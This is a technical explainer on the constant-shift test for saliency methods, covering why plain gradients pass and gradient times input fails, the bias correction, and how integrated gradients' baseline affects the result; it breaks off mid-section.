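# Input invariance and the constant-shift test for saliency methods

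## What do saliency methods compute, and what is the constant-shift test meant to catch?

A saliency method scores how much each part of an input mattered to a neural network's output. The input is usually an image and the parts, or features, are its pixels, though the same methods work on the words of a sentence. The scores are called attributions, and a heatmap of them laid over the image is called a saliency map. Engineers use these maps to check, for example, whether a classifier that correctly labeled an image "dog" relied on the dog or on the lawn behind it. There are many saliency methods, and they often produce quite different maps for the same image and network.

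In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to test whether a saliency map is reliable. They add the same fixed vector to every image in a dataset, adjust the network so that all its predictions stay the same, and check whether the map changes. The shift alters pixel values without moving the picture. The test is based on a general requirement they named input invariance, which is that a saliency method should respond to a transformation of the input only as the model does. If the map changes when the predictions do not, it reflects something other than the model's behaviour.

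The authors worked at Google Brain and the Technical University of Berlin. They posted the preprint on 2 November 2017, and that December Kindermans gave a short talk on it at *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*, a workshop at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). They also submitted the paper to another machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018, but it is not on ML Anthology's list of accepted papers. In 2019 Kindermans and colleagues published it as a fourteen-page chapter of the book *Explainable AI*.

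### Neurons, gradients and maps

The networks in question consist of layers of neurons. A neuron in the first layer takes the pixel values x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias:

z = w·x + b

The neuron then passes z through a nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Later layers do the same with the outputs of the previous layer, and the last layer produces a score for each class. For example, if a neuron has two input pixels with values 0.7 and 0.2, weights 1 and −1, and bias 0, then z = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and the ReLU outputs 0.5.

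The gradient of an output with respect to the input is a list of derivatives, one for each pixel. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel's value changes a little and the others stay fixed. For the two-pixel neuron, the gradient is (1, −1) when z is positive and (0, 0) when z is negative. The bias affects the gradient only by helping determine whether the ReLU is on.

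Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made saliency maps for image classifiers from the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. They started with a model whose class score is linear in the image I, w·I + b, so the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives at that image. A single backward pass computes all of them. The map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, or the largest absolute value among the colour channels for a colour image, so a small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

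### Three families of methods

Kindermans and colleagues sort saliency methods into gradients, signal methods and attribution methods. The third name can be confusing, because "attribution" is also the ordinary word for the scores that any saliency method gives. The three families return different things, as the two-pixel neuron illustrates.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses a two-pixel example to separate the three ideas. The quantity to predict, y, appears only in the first pixel, and an irrelevant disturbance adds the same amount to both pixels. If y is 0.5 and the disturbance is 0.2, the pixel values are 0.7 and 0.2. The weights 1 and −1 recover y exactly, because subtracting the second pixel from the first cancels the disturbance.

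A gradient method returns (1, −1), the sensitivity of the output to each pixel. This correctly describes what the neuron does, but the second pixel gets the same absolute score as the first even though it contains no information about y and only serves to cancel the disturbance.

Signal methods try to return the part of the input that activated the neurons, which here is (0.5, 0). The oldest of the three in the 2017 comparison is DeConvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). It runs a network's operations in reverse, from a chosen activation down to the pixels, and keeps only the positive part of the reconstruction at each layer. Guided Backprop, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, also applies the ReLUs of the forward pass, and it gave cleaner pictures. PatternNet instead uses data to estimate the direction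 in which each neuron's input varies with its output. On a linear model, however, DeConvNet and Guided Backprop both reduce to the gradient, as Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues point out, so on this example they would give (1, −1) again and miss the signal.

Attribution methods, in the narrow sense, split the output into shares, one for each pixel. For the two-pixel neuron, the ideal split multiplies the weights by the signal and gives (0.5, 0), so the first pixel accounts for the whole output. A cruder method, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. It gives (0.7, −0.2) because the pixel values still include the disturbance. Other attribution methods include integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a straight line of images ending at the input, and layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, which pass the output score back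 through the network layer by layer.

Both splits add up to 0.5, the neuron's output. This property, called completeness, distinguishes this family of methods from plain gradients, whose entries here sum to 0. Completeness constrains only the total, so two quite different sets of shares can satisfy it, as they do here.

### What the shares are measured against

In a second version of completeness, the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input being explained and the output at another input, called the reference. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue for using a reference on the grounds that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The reference, which they call a baseline, represents the absence of the cause. For image classifiers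 they suggest a black image. The score there is close to zero, so the two versions of completeness are nearly the same.

Their argument against plain gradients shows why a reference is useful. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient method gives the only feature no importance, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. A method that compares x = 2 with a reference of 0 can account for that increase.

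Both methods require someone to choose the reference. In deep Taylor decomposition, the reference is called the root point, and it must be a point where the function equals zero. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) treats the choice of root point as the one free variable of a Taylor decomposition. It suggests that a good root point removes the object and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, such as the same photograph with the building blurred out. Neither method mathematically determines which reference to use, and Kindermans and colleagues show photographs for which one method gives visibly different maps under two references.

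### The test in one picture

MNIST is a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. One copy might store blank background as 0 and full ink as 1, while another subtracts 1 from every pixel, making background −1 and ink 0. Both copies contain the same information, and a network that classifies the first will classify the second just as well after a small correction to its first-layer biases. An explanation of why the network classified an image as a 7 should therefore not depend on which copy the image came from. Methods that use the pixel values themselves may give different explanations for the two copies, because the same background pixel enters the calculation as 0 in one and −1 in the other.

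Shifts like this are routine preprocessing. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted each pixel's average value across the training images before training their network, and Simonyan and colleagues also trained on zero-centred images. If a saliency map depends on such a step, two teams whose networks behave identically could publish different explanations of the same prediction, and neither would have reason to suspect the preprocessing.

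Sundararajan and colleagues had already proposed a related axiom, implementation invariance, which requires a method to give two networks identical attributions if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however different the networks are inside. Their reason is that attribution means dividing credit for the output among the input features, and this definition doesn't involve the network's internal structure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a recent taxonomy, lists the axiom in the same form. The axiom doesn't apply to the original network f1 and the shifted network f2, because their outputs generally differ when both receive the same image. They agree only when f1 receives x and f2 receives x + m, where m is the shift. A method can therefore satisfy implementation invariance and still fail the shift test, which is why Kindermans and colleagues proposed input invariance as a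 second axiom alongside it.

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" says that gradients and signal methods would lose their input invariance if the networks being compared had different weights, even if their predictions were identical for every input. That may be true of some signal methods, but it is false for gradients, because two networks that compute the same function have the same derivatives wherever those exist.

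The weak point of the argument from MNIST is the reference image. It is in the same units as the data, so much of the argument depends on whether the experimenter shifts it along with the data.

### Why test for sameness at all?

There is no right answer to check a saliency map against. Kindermans and colleagues argue that knowing which pixels drove a decision would require full insight into how the network reached it, and a researcher with that insight would not need the map.

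Indirect checks have their own problems. One check alters the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how far the score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered images may look like nothing the network saw in training, and that the score may fall for that reason alone. Another check measures how much of the attribution lands inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. This penalises a method for correctly highlighting the surroundings when the network uses them, as with a butterfly on a leaf. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical check that could separate a misbehaving method from a misbehaving model or an artefact of the altered data, so they turned to axioms. In 2022, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar's *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* still named the missing ground truth as the obstacle to accurate evaluation, and they built synthetic tasks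 in which the right answer is known.

The constant-shift test can be used without knowing the correct saliency map, because it compares two cases whose correct maps must be the same. If that premise holds and a method gives different maps for the two cases, at least one map is wrong. Matching maps are much weaker evidence that the method is right, since both could be wrong in the same way. A procedure that returned a blank map for every image would pass. An edge detector would also pass on the two MNIST copies, because it doesn't use the network, and subtracting 1 from every pixel doesn't change the differences between neighbouring pixels.

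In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed tests for that opposite fault. They replace a network's trained weights with random ones, or train it on shuffled labels, and check whether the map changes. The shift test instead checks that the map stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Guided Backprop passes the shift test, but its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights. Plain gradients did well on both tests.

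## How can every input be shifted without changing the network's predictions?

The shift test needs two networks that make the same predictions on two versions of the same data. Kindermans and colleagues train only one network and obtain the other by editing its first-layer biases. If they trained a second network on the shifted images instead, it would have different weights and make different predictions on some images, so a change in the saliency map could come from the training rather than the shift.

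### The bias correction

Call the original network f1 and the shift m, a list with one number for each pixel. A first-layer neuron of f1, with weights w and bias b1, computes

z = w·x + b1

If this neuron receives the shifted image x + m, its sum becomes w·x + w·m + b1. The extra term w·m depends on the weights and the shift but not on the image, so it is the same number for every image in the dataset. A single change to the bias removes it:

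b2 = b1 − w·m

With the new bias, the neuron's sum for the shifted image is

w·(x + m) + b2 = w·x + w·m + b1 − w·m = w·x + b1 = z

Making this change in every first-layer neuron produces the shifted network, f2. For a shifted image, its first layer outputs exactly the numbers that f1's first layer outputs for the original. The later layers are the same in both networks, so the final outputs match too:

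f2(x + m) = f1(x)

Kindermans and colleagues call m the "mean shift" because adding it to every image moves the average of the dataset by m. They describe the correction in words as adding the mean shift to the biases, but their formula correctly subtracts w·m. The derivation doesn't depend on the later layers, so it works for a network of any depth whose first operation is a weighted sum plus a bias.

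The equation f2(u) = f1(u − m) holds for any image u, including images outside the dataset. Many saliency methods run the network on such images. Integrated gradients, for example, uses a line of intermediate images, and SmoothGrad averages the maps of several copies of the image with random noise added. f2 gives the same output on the shifted version of each of these images as f1 gives on the original. Comparing two SmoothGrad maps exactly requires using the same random noise for both networks.

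The gradients match for the same reason. A small change to u changes u − m by the same amount, so the derivatives of f2 at x + m equal the derivatives of f1 at x. Both networks have the same weights, and the same ReLUs are on at these inputs.

A network with two pixels and no ReLU is enough to check the arithmetic. Let

f1(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

where x₁ and x₂ are the two pixel values. For the image (1, 0.5), the output is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Now subtract 1 from both pixels, so that m = (−1, −1). Then w·m = −2 + 1 = −1, and the new bias is 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5. The shifted image is (0, −0.5), and f2 gives 0 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

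| | Original network f1 | Shifted network f2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| Weights | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Bias | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

Only the input and the bias differ, so a saliency method can fail the test only if its scores depend on one of them.

### Same weights, different functions

The networks f1 and f2 produce the same output only for corresponding inputs, although *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* at one point describes them as having "an identical f(x)". When both networks in the example receive the same image, f2's output is exactly 1 higher. For the image (0, −0.5), f1 outputs 1 and f2 outputs 2. In a deep network, the gap varies from image to image because the extra amount passes through the ReLUs.

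Because the functions differ, implementation invariance requires nothing of this pair. To state input invariance formally, write A(f, x) for the attributions that a method gives for network f and input x. Under a constant shift, the requirement is

A(f2, x + m) = A(f1, x) for every x

The two sides must agree pixel by pixel.

A batch-normalization layer rescales the outputs of the layer before it. An engineer can merge it into a neighbouring layer, which changes the network's weights but not its output for any input. Implementation invariance therefore applies to the original and merged networks. Pahde (2023) notes in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* that many explanation methods nevertheless break implementation invariance because of such layers, and merging the layers is a proposed remedy. Implementation invariance does not apply to the two networks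 in the shift test, because they compute different functions despite having the same weights.

Some shifts need no correction to the bias. In the two-pixel example, m = (1, 2) gives w·m = 2 − 2 = 0, so the bias stays at 0.5 and f2 is the same as f1. The images (1, 0.5) and (2, 2.5) both produce an output of 2, and input invariance requires the method to give them identical attributions. Implementation invariance compares two networks on one input, so it does not apply to one network on two inputs. Input invariance is a strong requirement in this case, because someone who saw only the network and the two images could not tell that one image is a re-encoding of the other.

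Some methods need a reference, which the notation A(f, x) omits, so the equation does not specify whether the reference should also shift by m.

### The MNIST experiment

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST with a three-layer perceptron, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Each layer had 1,024 ReLU neurons. They trained the network for 10 epochs, or passes through the training images, with mini-batch stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of images.

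The original network received pixel values from 0 to 1. The shift was −1 for every pixel, so f2 received values from −1 to 0. With this shift, w·m is minus the sum of the neuron's weights, so the correction adds that sum to the bias. The correction changes 1,024 biases in a network with well over a million parameters.

Both networks classified 98.3% of the images correctly, and the construction guarantees that their accuracies match. Better classifiers existed, but Kindermans and colleagues say the gap in accuracy does not significantly influence their results. This seems right, since the algebra holds however well the network is trained.

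For each saliency method, they then made one heatmap from f1 and the original digit and another from f2 and the shifted digit. They compared the two side by side by eye and reported no numerical measure of the difference. Comparing by eye is enough to catch large failures, such as a blank background that lights up in only one map. But it can't distinguish identical maps from nearly identical ones, so the firmest evidence that a method passes is a derivation showing that its two maps must be equal.

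The paper describes the experiment's model inconsistently, first as a convolutional neural network, the usual kind for images, and in the next sentence as a perceptron. The difference matters because the bias correction is exact for a perceptron under any shift but can fail for a convolutional network.

### Where the correction stops being exact

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Each filter uses the same weights and the same bias at every position, and its grid of outputs is called a channel. The layer therefore has one bias per channel, so a single correction to that bias must work for the sums at every position.

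In the middle of the image, changing a filter's bias can cancel a uniform shift. For example, if a 3 × 3 filter has nine weights of 0.1 and every pixel is shifted by −1, the filter's weighted sum falls by 0.9, and adding 0.9 to the bias restores the original output.

At the border, part of the filter falls outside the image, and most convolutional networks fill the missing positions with zeros (zero padding). The network adds these zeros after the experimenter has shifted the image, so the shift doesn't change them. In a corner, the filter covers four real pixels and five zeros. The shift lowers the sum by only 0.4, but the bias still adds 0.9, so the result is 0.5 too high. Along the edges, where the filter covers six pixels and three zeros, the result is 0.3 too high. On a 28 × 28 MNIST image with one ring of padding, 108 of the 784 positions get a wrong value. Later convolutional layers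 spread the error towards the middle.

On MNIST, zero padding extends the blank background in the original encoding. In the shifted encoding, zero represents full ink, so the padding forms a solid frame around every digit. The two networks then no longer receive corresponding images, so their predictions can differ, and a change in the saliency map may correctly reflect a change in the model.

Padding the shifted image with −1, or in general with the shift value, fixes this problem because the border then shifts with the image. Only the first layer needs this padding. Later layers can keep padding with zeros because the outputs they pad are already the same in both networks. A first layer without padding doesn't have this problem.

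In a colour image, the experimenter can shift red, green and blue by different amounts. A filter has separate weights for each colour, and one bias can still correct the sum. If the shifts differ, each colour needs its own padding value.

A shift that varies across the image is harder to offset in a convolutional network than in a perceptron. Kindermans and colleagues also added a picture of a checkered box to every digit. Their perceptron needs no special treatment for this shift, because each neuron has its own bias and covers the whole image from a fixed position. A convolutional filter would cover light squares at some positions and dark squares at others, so w·m would vary and each position would need its own bias. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted per-pixel averages, which is also a shift that varies across the image.

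Standard software does not allow for this. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, accepts only one bias per channel in a convolution, as a programmer complained in the PyTorch forum thread *Manually adding biases to convolution gives wrong results*. Other networks have no first-layer bias to correct, so an experimenter would have to add one. For example, the convolutional layers of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, have no biases, as another forum thread, *Replacing nn.Conv2d with standardized convolutions but keeping weight values*, mentions.

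A simpler construction avoids all of these problems. Since f2(u) = f1(u − m), one can keep the original network unchanged and subtract m from the input first. The padding then comes after the subtraction, so the predictions match exactly for any shift and any architecture. Programmers already use fixed steps of this kind, such as code from Idiap, a Swiss research institute, that puts a normalization step with preset means and standard deviations in front of any other network. The experimenter must still compute the attributions for the shifted image, before the subtraction. If they were computed after it, every deterministic method would pass trivially, because both networks would receive the same numbers.

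### The test as software

Quantus, an open-source Python toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes the test as a ready-made metric for images, tables and time series. The user supplies a model, a batch of inputs with their labels, and a function that computes attributions. The metric adds a constant to the inputs, −1 by default, and adjusts the model's bias to compensate. A helper function makes this adjustment using the formula b2 = b1 − w·m and returns a new model with the altered first layer. The metric then computes the attributions again and returns True for each input whose attributions are unchanged, and False otherwise.

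The shift has to be a single number, so the metric can't reproduce the checkered-box experiment. Its documentation also describes it as an implementation of the "Completeness test", but completeness is a different property.

Two settings, both off by default, make the test easier to pass. One takes the absolute value of every attribution, so a score that changes from −0.2 to 0.2 counts as unchanged. The other normalizes each map, using its maximum by default, which can hide a change in overall scale. None of the documented settings shifts a method's reference along with the data, so a user who wants that has to build it into the attribution function.

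The documentation does not specify how close two attributions must be to count as unchanged, or how the correction treats padding. Closeness matters because computers round numbers, so subtracting 1 from 0.1 and adding it back gives 0.09999999999999998 in standard double precision. The programmer on the PyTorch forum had the same problem when adding biases by hand after a convolution. The results differed from those of the built-in operation in 32-bit arithmetic but matched them in 64-bit arithmetic.

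If a neuron's sum is extremely close to zero, a tiny rounding error can switch its ReLU on or off. The network's output barely changes, but the gradient loses or gains everything that passes through that neuron. A strict test for equality could therefore fail a method that would pass in exact arithmetic, and even a small tolerance might not always prevent this.

A tutorial notebook for Quantus runs the metric on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs, with plain gradients as the saliency method. The metric returns True for 19 images and False for one. The images are already normalized using standard deviations of about 0.22 to 0.23 on a 0-to-1 scale, so a shift of −1 darkens them by a little less than a quarter of the full range. On MNIST, the same shift moves every pixel by the full range.

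The gradients of f1 and f2 are provably equal, so the one False result must come from how the software built or compared the two cases. It is hard to tell which. Uncorrected padding should affect nearly every photograph, not just one in twenty, and so should requiring exact equality in 32-bit arithmetic. A flipped ReLU could explain a single failure if the comparison allowed some tolerance.

The saved result may also come from outdated code. It lists 20 values, but the notebook now loads 17 images and doesn't record which version of the toolkit produced the values. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus* lists a change to the input-invariance metric in version 0.3.3, but the release notes don't explain what changed. The developers warn on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, that the original authors have not verified the toolkit's metrics and that the implementations may differ from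 theirs.

Anyone running the test on a convolutional network can guard against these problems by first checking that f2(x + m) and f1(x) agree to within rounding error, then running plain gradients as a control. If the gradients differ noticeably, the set-up is at fault, and another method's failure on it is not yet evidence against that method.

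## Why do plain gradients pass the test while gradient times input fails?

A computer finds a gradient by working backwards from the output to the pixels. It multiplies by the weights at each layer. At each ReLU, it passes a value on if the ReLU is on and replaces it with 0 if it is off. As the previous section showed, the weights and the on/off pattern are the same in both networks. The pixel values and first-layer biases differ, but they affect the backward pass only through that pattern.

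Guided Backprop and DeConvNet differ from plain gradients only in how they treat values at the ReLUs. Neither uses a pixel value or a bias there, so both must also pass. In the MNIST experiment, *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* found identical heatmaps from the two networks for plain gradients, Guided Backprop and PatternNet.

### PatternNet passes if its patterns carry over

In the backward pass, PatternNet replaces each neuron's weights with a pattern, which is the signal direction estimated from data. If f2 reuses the patterns of f1, the two maps are identical. But a team with only the shifted data would estimate the patterns from those data, and the result would then depend on the estimation formula.

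In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans and colleagues give two formulas. One divides the covariance between the neuron's input x and its sum y by the variance of y. Adding a constant to x doesn't change a covariance, so these patterns survive the shift. The other is for neurons with a ReLU, and it uses E₊, the average over only those images that turn the neuron on:

a₊ = v / (w·v), where v = E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]

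If x becomes x + m, v gains the term m(E₊[y] − E[y]). Unless the neuron is always on, the average of y is higher among images that turn it on than among all images, so the extra term isn't zero. The pattern therefore changes unless m points along v.

The change can be large, as in the case of a neuron with weights (1, −1), no bias and a dataset of two images. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) give sums of 1 and −1, and the formula gives the pattern (1, 0). Subtracting 1 from every pixel turns the images into (0, −1) and (−1, 0). The sums stay the same without any bias correction, but the pattern becomes (0, −1), so the signal moves entirely from the first pixel to the second. Two images are an extreme case, but the extra term appears in larger datasets too. Kindermans and colleagues found that the ReLU formula worked best in fully connected layers, the only kind in the MNIST perceptron.

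### Passing by not depending on the bias

Plain gradients pass partly because they are often insensitive to changes in a network's biases. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives the example of a small network, w₁·ReLU(w₀x + b₀) + b₁. Its gradient does not depend on b₁, and small changes in b₀ usually don't affect it either. Replacing b₁ with a random number would therefore change every output but no gradient map. Srinivas and Fleuret count this as a failure of the randomization check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed. The same insensitivity helps gradients pass the shift test, which changes biases in a way that should not matter.

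### What multiplying by the pixel values does

If g is the gradient, which is the same for both networks, gradient times input gives the shifted image the attributions

g ⊙ (x + m) = g ⊙ x + g ⊙ m

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The attributions change by exactly m times the gradient.

In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the gradient is (2, −1) and the image is (1, 0.5), so gradient times input gives (2, −0.5). After the shift of −1, the image is (0, −0.5) and the attributions are (0, 0.5), though the prediction is still 2. The first pixel goes from the largest score to zero, and the second changes from evidence against the output to evidence for it.

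On MNIST, the shift of −1 changes the attribution of a pixel with value x and gradient g from gx to −g(1 − x). The attribution of a full-ink pixel goes from g to 0, and that of a blank background pixel goes from 0 to −g. The original map therefore shows the gradient only where there is ink, so it looks like the digit, while the shifted map shows the gradient with its sign reversed in the background. Only the grey pixels at the edges of strokes can have nonzero scores in both maps, and those scores have opposite signs.

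The original map looks more sensible because ink is stored as 1. But blank space can also matter to a classifier. For example, the gaps on the left side of a 3 distinguish it from an 8. In the original encoding, gradient times input can't give those gaps any credit, whatever the network has learned. In the shifted encoding, it can credit the gaps but not the strokes.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues described this problem in *SmoothGrad* (2017), a few months before the shift test appeared. They give the example of a classifier that correctly recognizes a black ball on a white background. If black is 0, a map multiplied by the input will never highlight the ball. They also warn that multiplying by the image makes maps look sharper, and that some of this sharpness may come from the image itself, since an edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even where the gradients have none.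 *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) makes a similar criticism of one rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, under which an input of 0 can't receive any relevance, and calls this "an obvious sign of bias".

There is a good reason to multiply, though. As Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge, if the output is a weighted sum, the weight times the pixel value is a natural measure of what that pixel contributed. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove something stronger. They consider methods with three properties: the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the output at a baseline x′, a feature that never affects the output gets 0, and the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. For a smooth model, any such method gives

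gradient ⊙ (x − x′) + a remainder

The remainder depends on how curved the function is, so it is zero for a linear model. These three properties therefore determine the attributions for the two-pixel network once a baseline is chosen. With an all-zero baseline, the attribution is gradient times input.

This formula multiplies by the pixel's distance from x′, which a shift changes only if x′ is not shifted too. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, every additive method needs a reference point, whether or not it states one, and many gradient implementations use all zeros. On that view, gradient times input uses the all-zero image as its reference, but the user never chose it and has no setting to change it.

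*DAVE* (2026), a method for vision transformers (image models that process a picture as a sequence of patches), still multiplies by the input. It estimates how the network transforms its input, averages that estimate over small distortions of the image, and multiplies the result by the image pixel by pixel. A constant shift should therefore affect its maps in the same way as it affects those of gradient times input.

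### Averaging over noise does not help

SmoothGrad averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the image and can be used with any gradient-based saliency method. Smilkov and colleagues proposed it because a deep network's derivatives can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, so a local average may be more meaningful than the derivative at one point. For an ImageNet classifier, they got good maps with a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

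If both networks get the same noise, each noisy copy of the shifted image equals a noisy copy of the original plus the shift m. When the method SmoothGrad wraps passes the test, the two networks' maps match for every copy, so their averages match too. When that method is gradient times input, each copy's map changes by m times that copy's gradient, so the average map changes by m times the average gradient. Averaging over many copies reduces the noise but doesn't remove the shift, which is the same in every copy. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* reports the same pattern on MNIST, where SmoothGrad passed with gradients and signal methods and failed with gradient times input.

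The noise level is one implementation detail that can spoil the comparison. Smilkov and colleagues set it as a fraction of the difference between the largest and smallest pixel values. Subtracting 1 from every pixel doesn't change that difference, but adding a picture such as the checkered box can, so the experimenter should reuse the noise level from f1.

Clipping can also make plain gradients appear to fail the test. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad as keeping every noisy copy of the image within the range from 0 to 1. The shifted MNIST images run from −1 to 0, where 0 is full ink. If the experimenter forgets to shift the clipping limits too, the whole background becomes ink, and f2 receives an almost solid square instead of a digit.

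### Where the lost credit goes

The two-pixel network outputs 2 in both encodings, but the gradient-times-input scores add up to 1.5 before the shift and 0.5 after it. The bias contributes the rest, which is 0.5 before the shift and 1.5 after it.

Srinivas and Fleuret start from ReLU networks that have no biases. Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output, and the same holds for any positive factor. It follows that the output equals the gradient times the input, summed over the pixels. To handle biases, they treat each one as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The same result then gives

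output = gradient·input + bias gradient·bias

where the bias gradient lists the rate at which the output changes with each bias in the network. The equation is exact. In the two-pixel network there is one bias and its rate is 1, so the bias share is the bias itself.

| | Original network f1 | Shifted network f2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
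| Sum over the pixels | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Bias share | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Output | 2 | 2 |

The shift changes the sum over the pixels by w·m, which is −1 here, and changes the bias share by the opposite amount. In a deeper network, this happens at every first-layer neuron, in proportion to how strongly the output depends on that neuron. The shares of the later layers' biases don't change. The split of a prediction between pixels and biases therefore depends partly on how the input is encoded, and gradient times input includes only the pixels' part.

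The bias share can also carry information about the image, because the ReLUs determine which biases reach the output. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) mentions a model that used only the bias share and still classified more than 30% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with about 1% for guessing. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

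Srinivas and Fleuret propose reporting both the gradient for the pixels and the bias gradient times the bias for the neurons, a pair they call the full-gradient. The pixel part passes the shift test, but the neuron part fails because the first-layer biases are different in f2.

They also combine the parts into a single picture, FullGrad. In a convolutional network, the bias shares of each channel form a grid that can be enlarged to the size of the image. FullGrad takes the absolute values of each grid, rescales them to between 0 and 1, and adds all the grids to a similarly processed map of gradient times input. A gain in one map can then no longer cancel a loss in another, so FullGrad will generally fail the shift test even though the exact total passes. FullGrad also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image. On the MNIST perceptron, it would therefore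 reduce to the absolute value of gradient times input.

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) trained versions of three well-known image classifiers without biases, and for such networks gradient times input adds up to the output. But removing the biases doesn't solve the problem, because if b1 is 0, then b2 is −w·m, so the shifted network generally has biases even when the original has none. A ReLU network without biases always outputs 0 for an all-zero image, so a network can be free of biases in both encodings only if its output is 0 for both blank images.

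### Does completeness rule out passing?

Srinivas and Fleuret's main theoretical result could suggest that failures like this are unavoidable. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions in which the same ReLUs are on, and within each region the output is w·x + b for fixed w and b. They say that a saliency map has weak dependence on the input if it depends only on the w and b of the input's region, which makes it constant within each region. Plain gradients, Guided Backprop and DeConvNet have this property. Gradient times input does not, because its scores change with the pixel values even within a region.

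Their definition of completeness is looser than the usual one, which requires the scores to add up to the output. It requires only that some formula can recover the output from the map and the image. In a version with a baseline, the formula recovers the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, and it may also use the baseline and its map.

"Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization" proves that no saliency map can be both complete and weakly dependent on the input in general. With D pixels, the linear function in a region has D weights and a bias, which makes D + 1 numbers, but the map has only D. Two different functions must therefore share a map, and a formula that computes the output from the map and the image can't be correct for both. Strictly, the proof needs the map to vary continuously with the weights and bias, because otherwise two numbers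 could be packed into one by interleaving their digits, though no practical saliency method does anything like that.

Exceptions include a ReLU network without biases, and the baseline version when the image and the baseline lie in the same region, because the bias then cancels. In the linear two-pixel network, the gradient (2, −1) is enough to recover the difference between any two outputs.

Integrated gradients is complete, so it can't have weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function of two inputs that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives

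- (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5)
- (4, 4) at the point (2, 2)
- (10, 6) at the point (4, 4)

All three points are in the region where the output is 3x₁ + x₂, so x₁ has three times the effect of x₂ at each of them. Yet x₂ gets more credit at the nearest point and less at the farthest.

The reversal doesn't depend on this function's jumps at the edges of its regions, which a ReLU network's output can't have. For x₁ + 3x₂ + 4·ReLU(x₁ − 1), which has no jumps, integrated gradients gives (3.5, 4.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (16, 12) at (4, 4), while the gradient is (5, 3) at both points. Srinivas and Fleuret call such results counter-intuitive, and they are if the question is how a small change to the current input would affect the output. Integrated gradients instead divides the output's total change from the baseline among the inputs, and near the baseline x₂ accounts for most of that change.

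Srinivas and Fleuret describe input invariance as "a stronger form" of weak dependence. If that were right, every method that passed the shift test would have weak dependence, and no complete method could pass except in the special cases. They suggest that the counter-intuitive behaviour other researchers have reported may be unavoidable, and they cite the shift test as an example.

Their own example contradicts this for constant shifts. Suppose we subtract 1 from both inputs, adjust the function to compensate, and move the baseline from (0, 0) to (−1, −1). The point (4, 4) becomes (3, 3), but its difference from the baseline is still (4, 4). The gradients along the line between them are also unchanged, so integrated gradients still gives (10, 6). The same argument works for any function and any constant shift. Integrated gradients with a baseline that moves with the data is complete and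 passes the test, without having weak dependence.

Weak dependence does not guarantee passing the shift test either. A map that gave every pixel the value of b for the current region would satisfy weak dependence, but in the two-pixel network its scores would change from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 1.5) under the shift. Weak dependence restricts how a map may vary between images for one network, whereas the shift test compares two networks with different biases. The impossibility result therefore does not explain why gradient times input fails. Gradient times input fails because its reference is fixed at zero, while a complete method can pass if its reference moves with the data.

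## Which baselines make integrated gradients pass?

Whether integrated gradients (IG) passes the shift test depends on its reference, the baseline. For an image x and a baseline x′, the attribution of pixel i is

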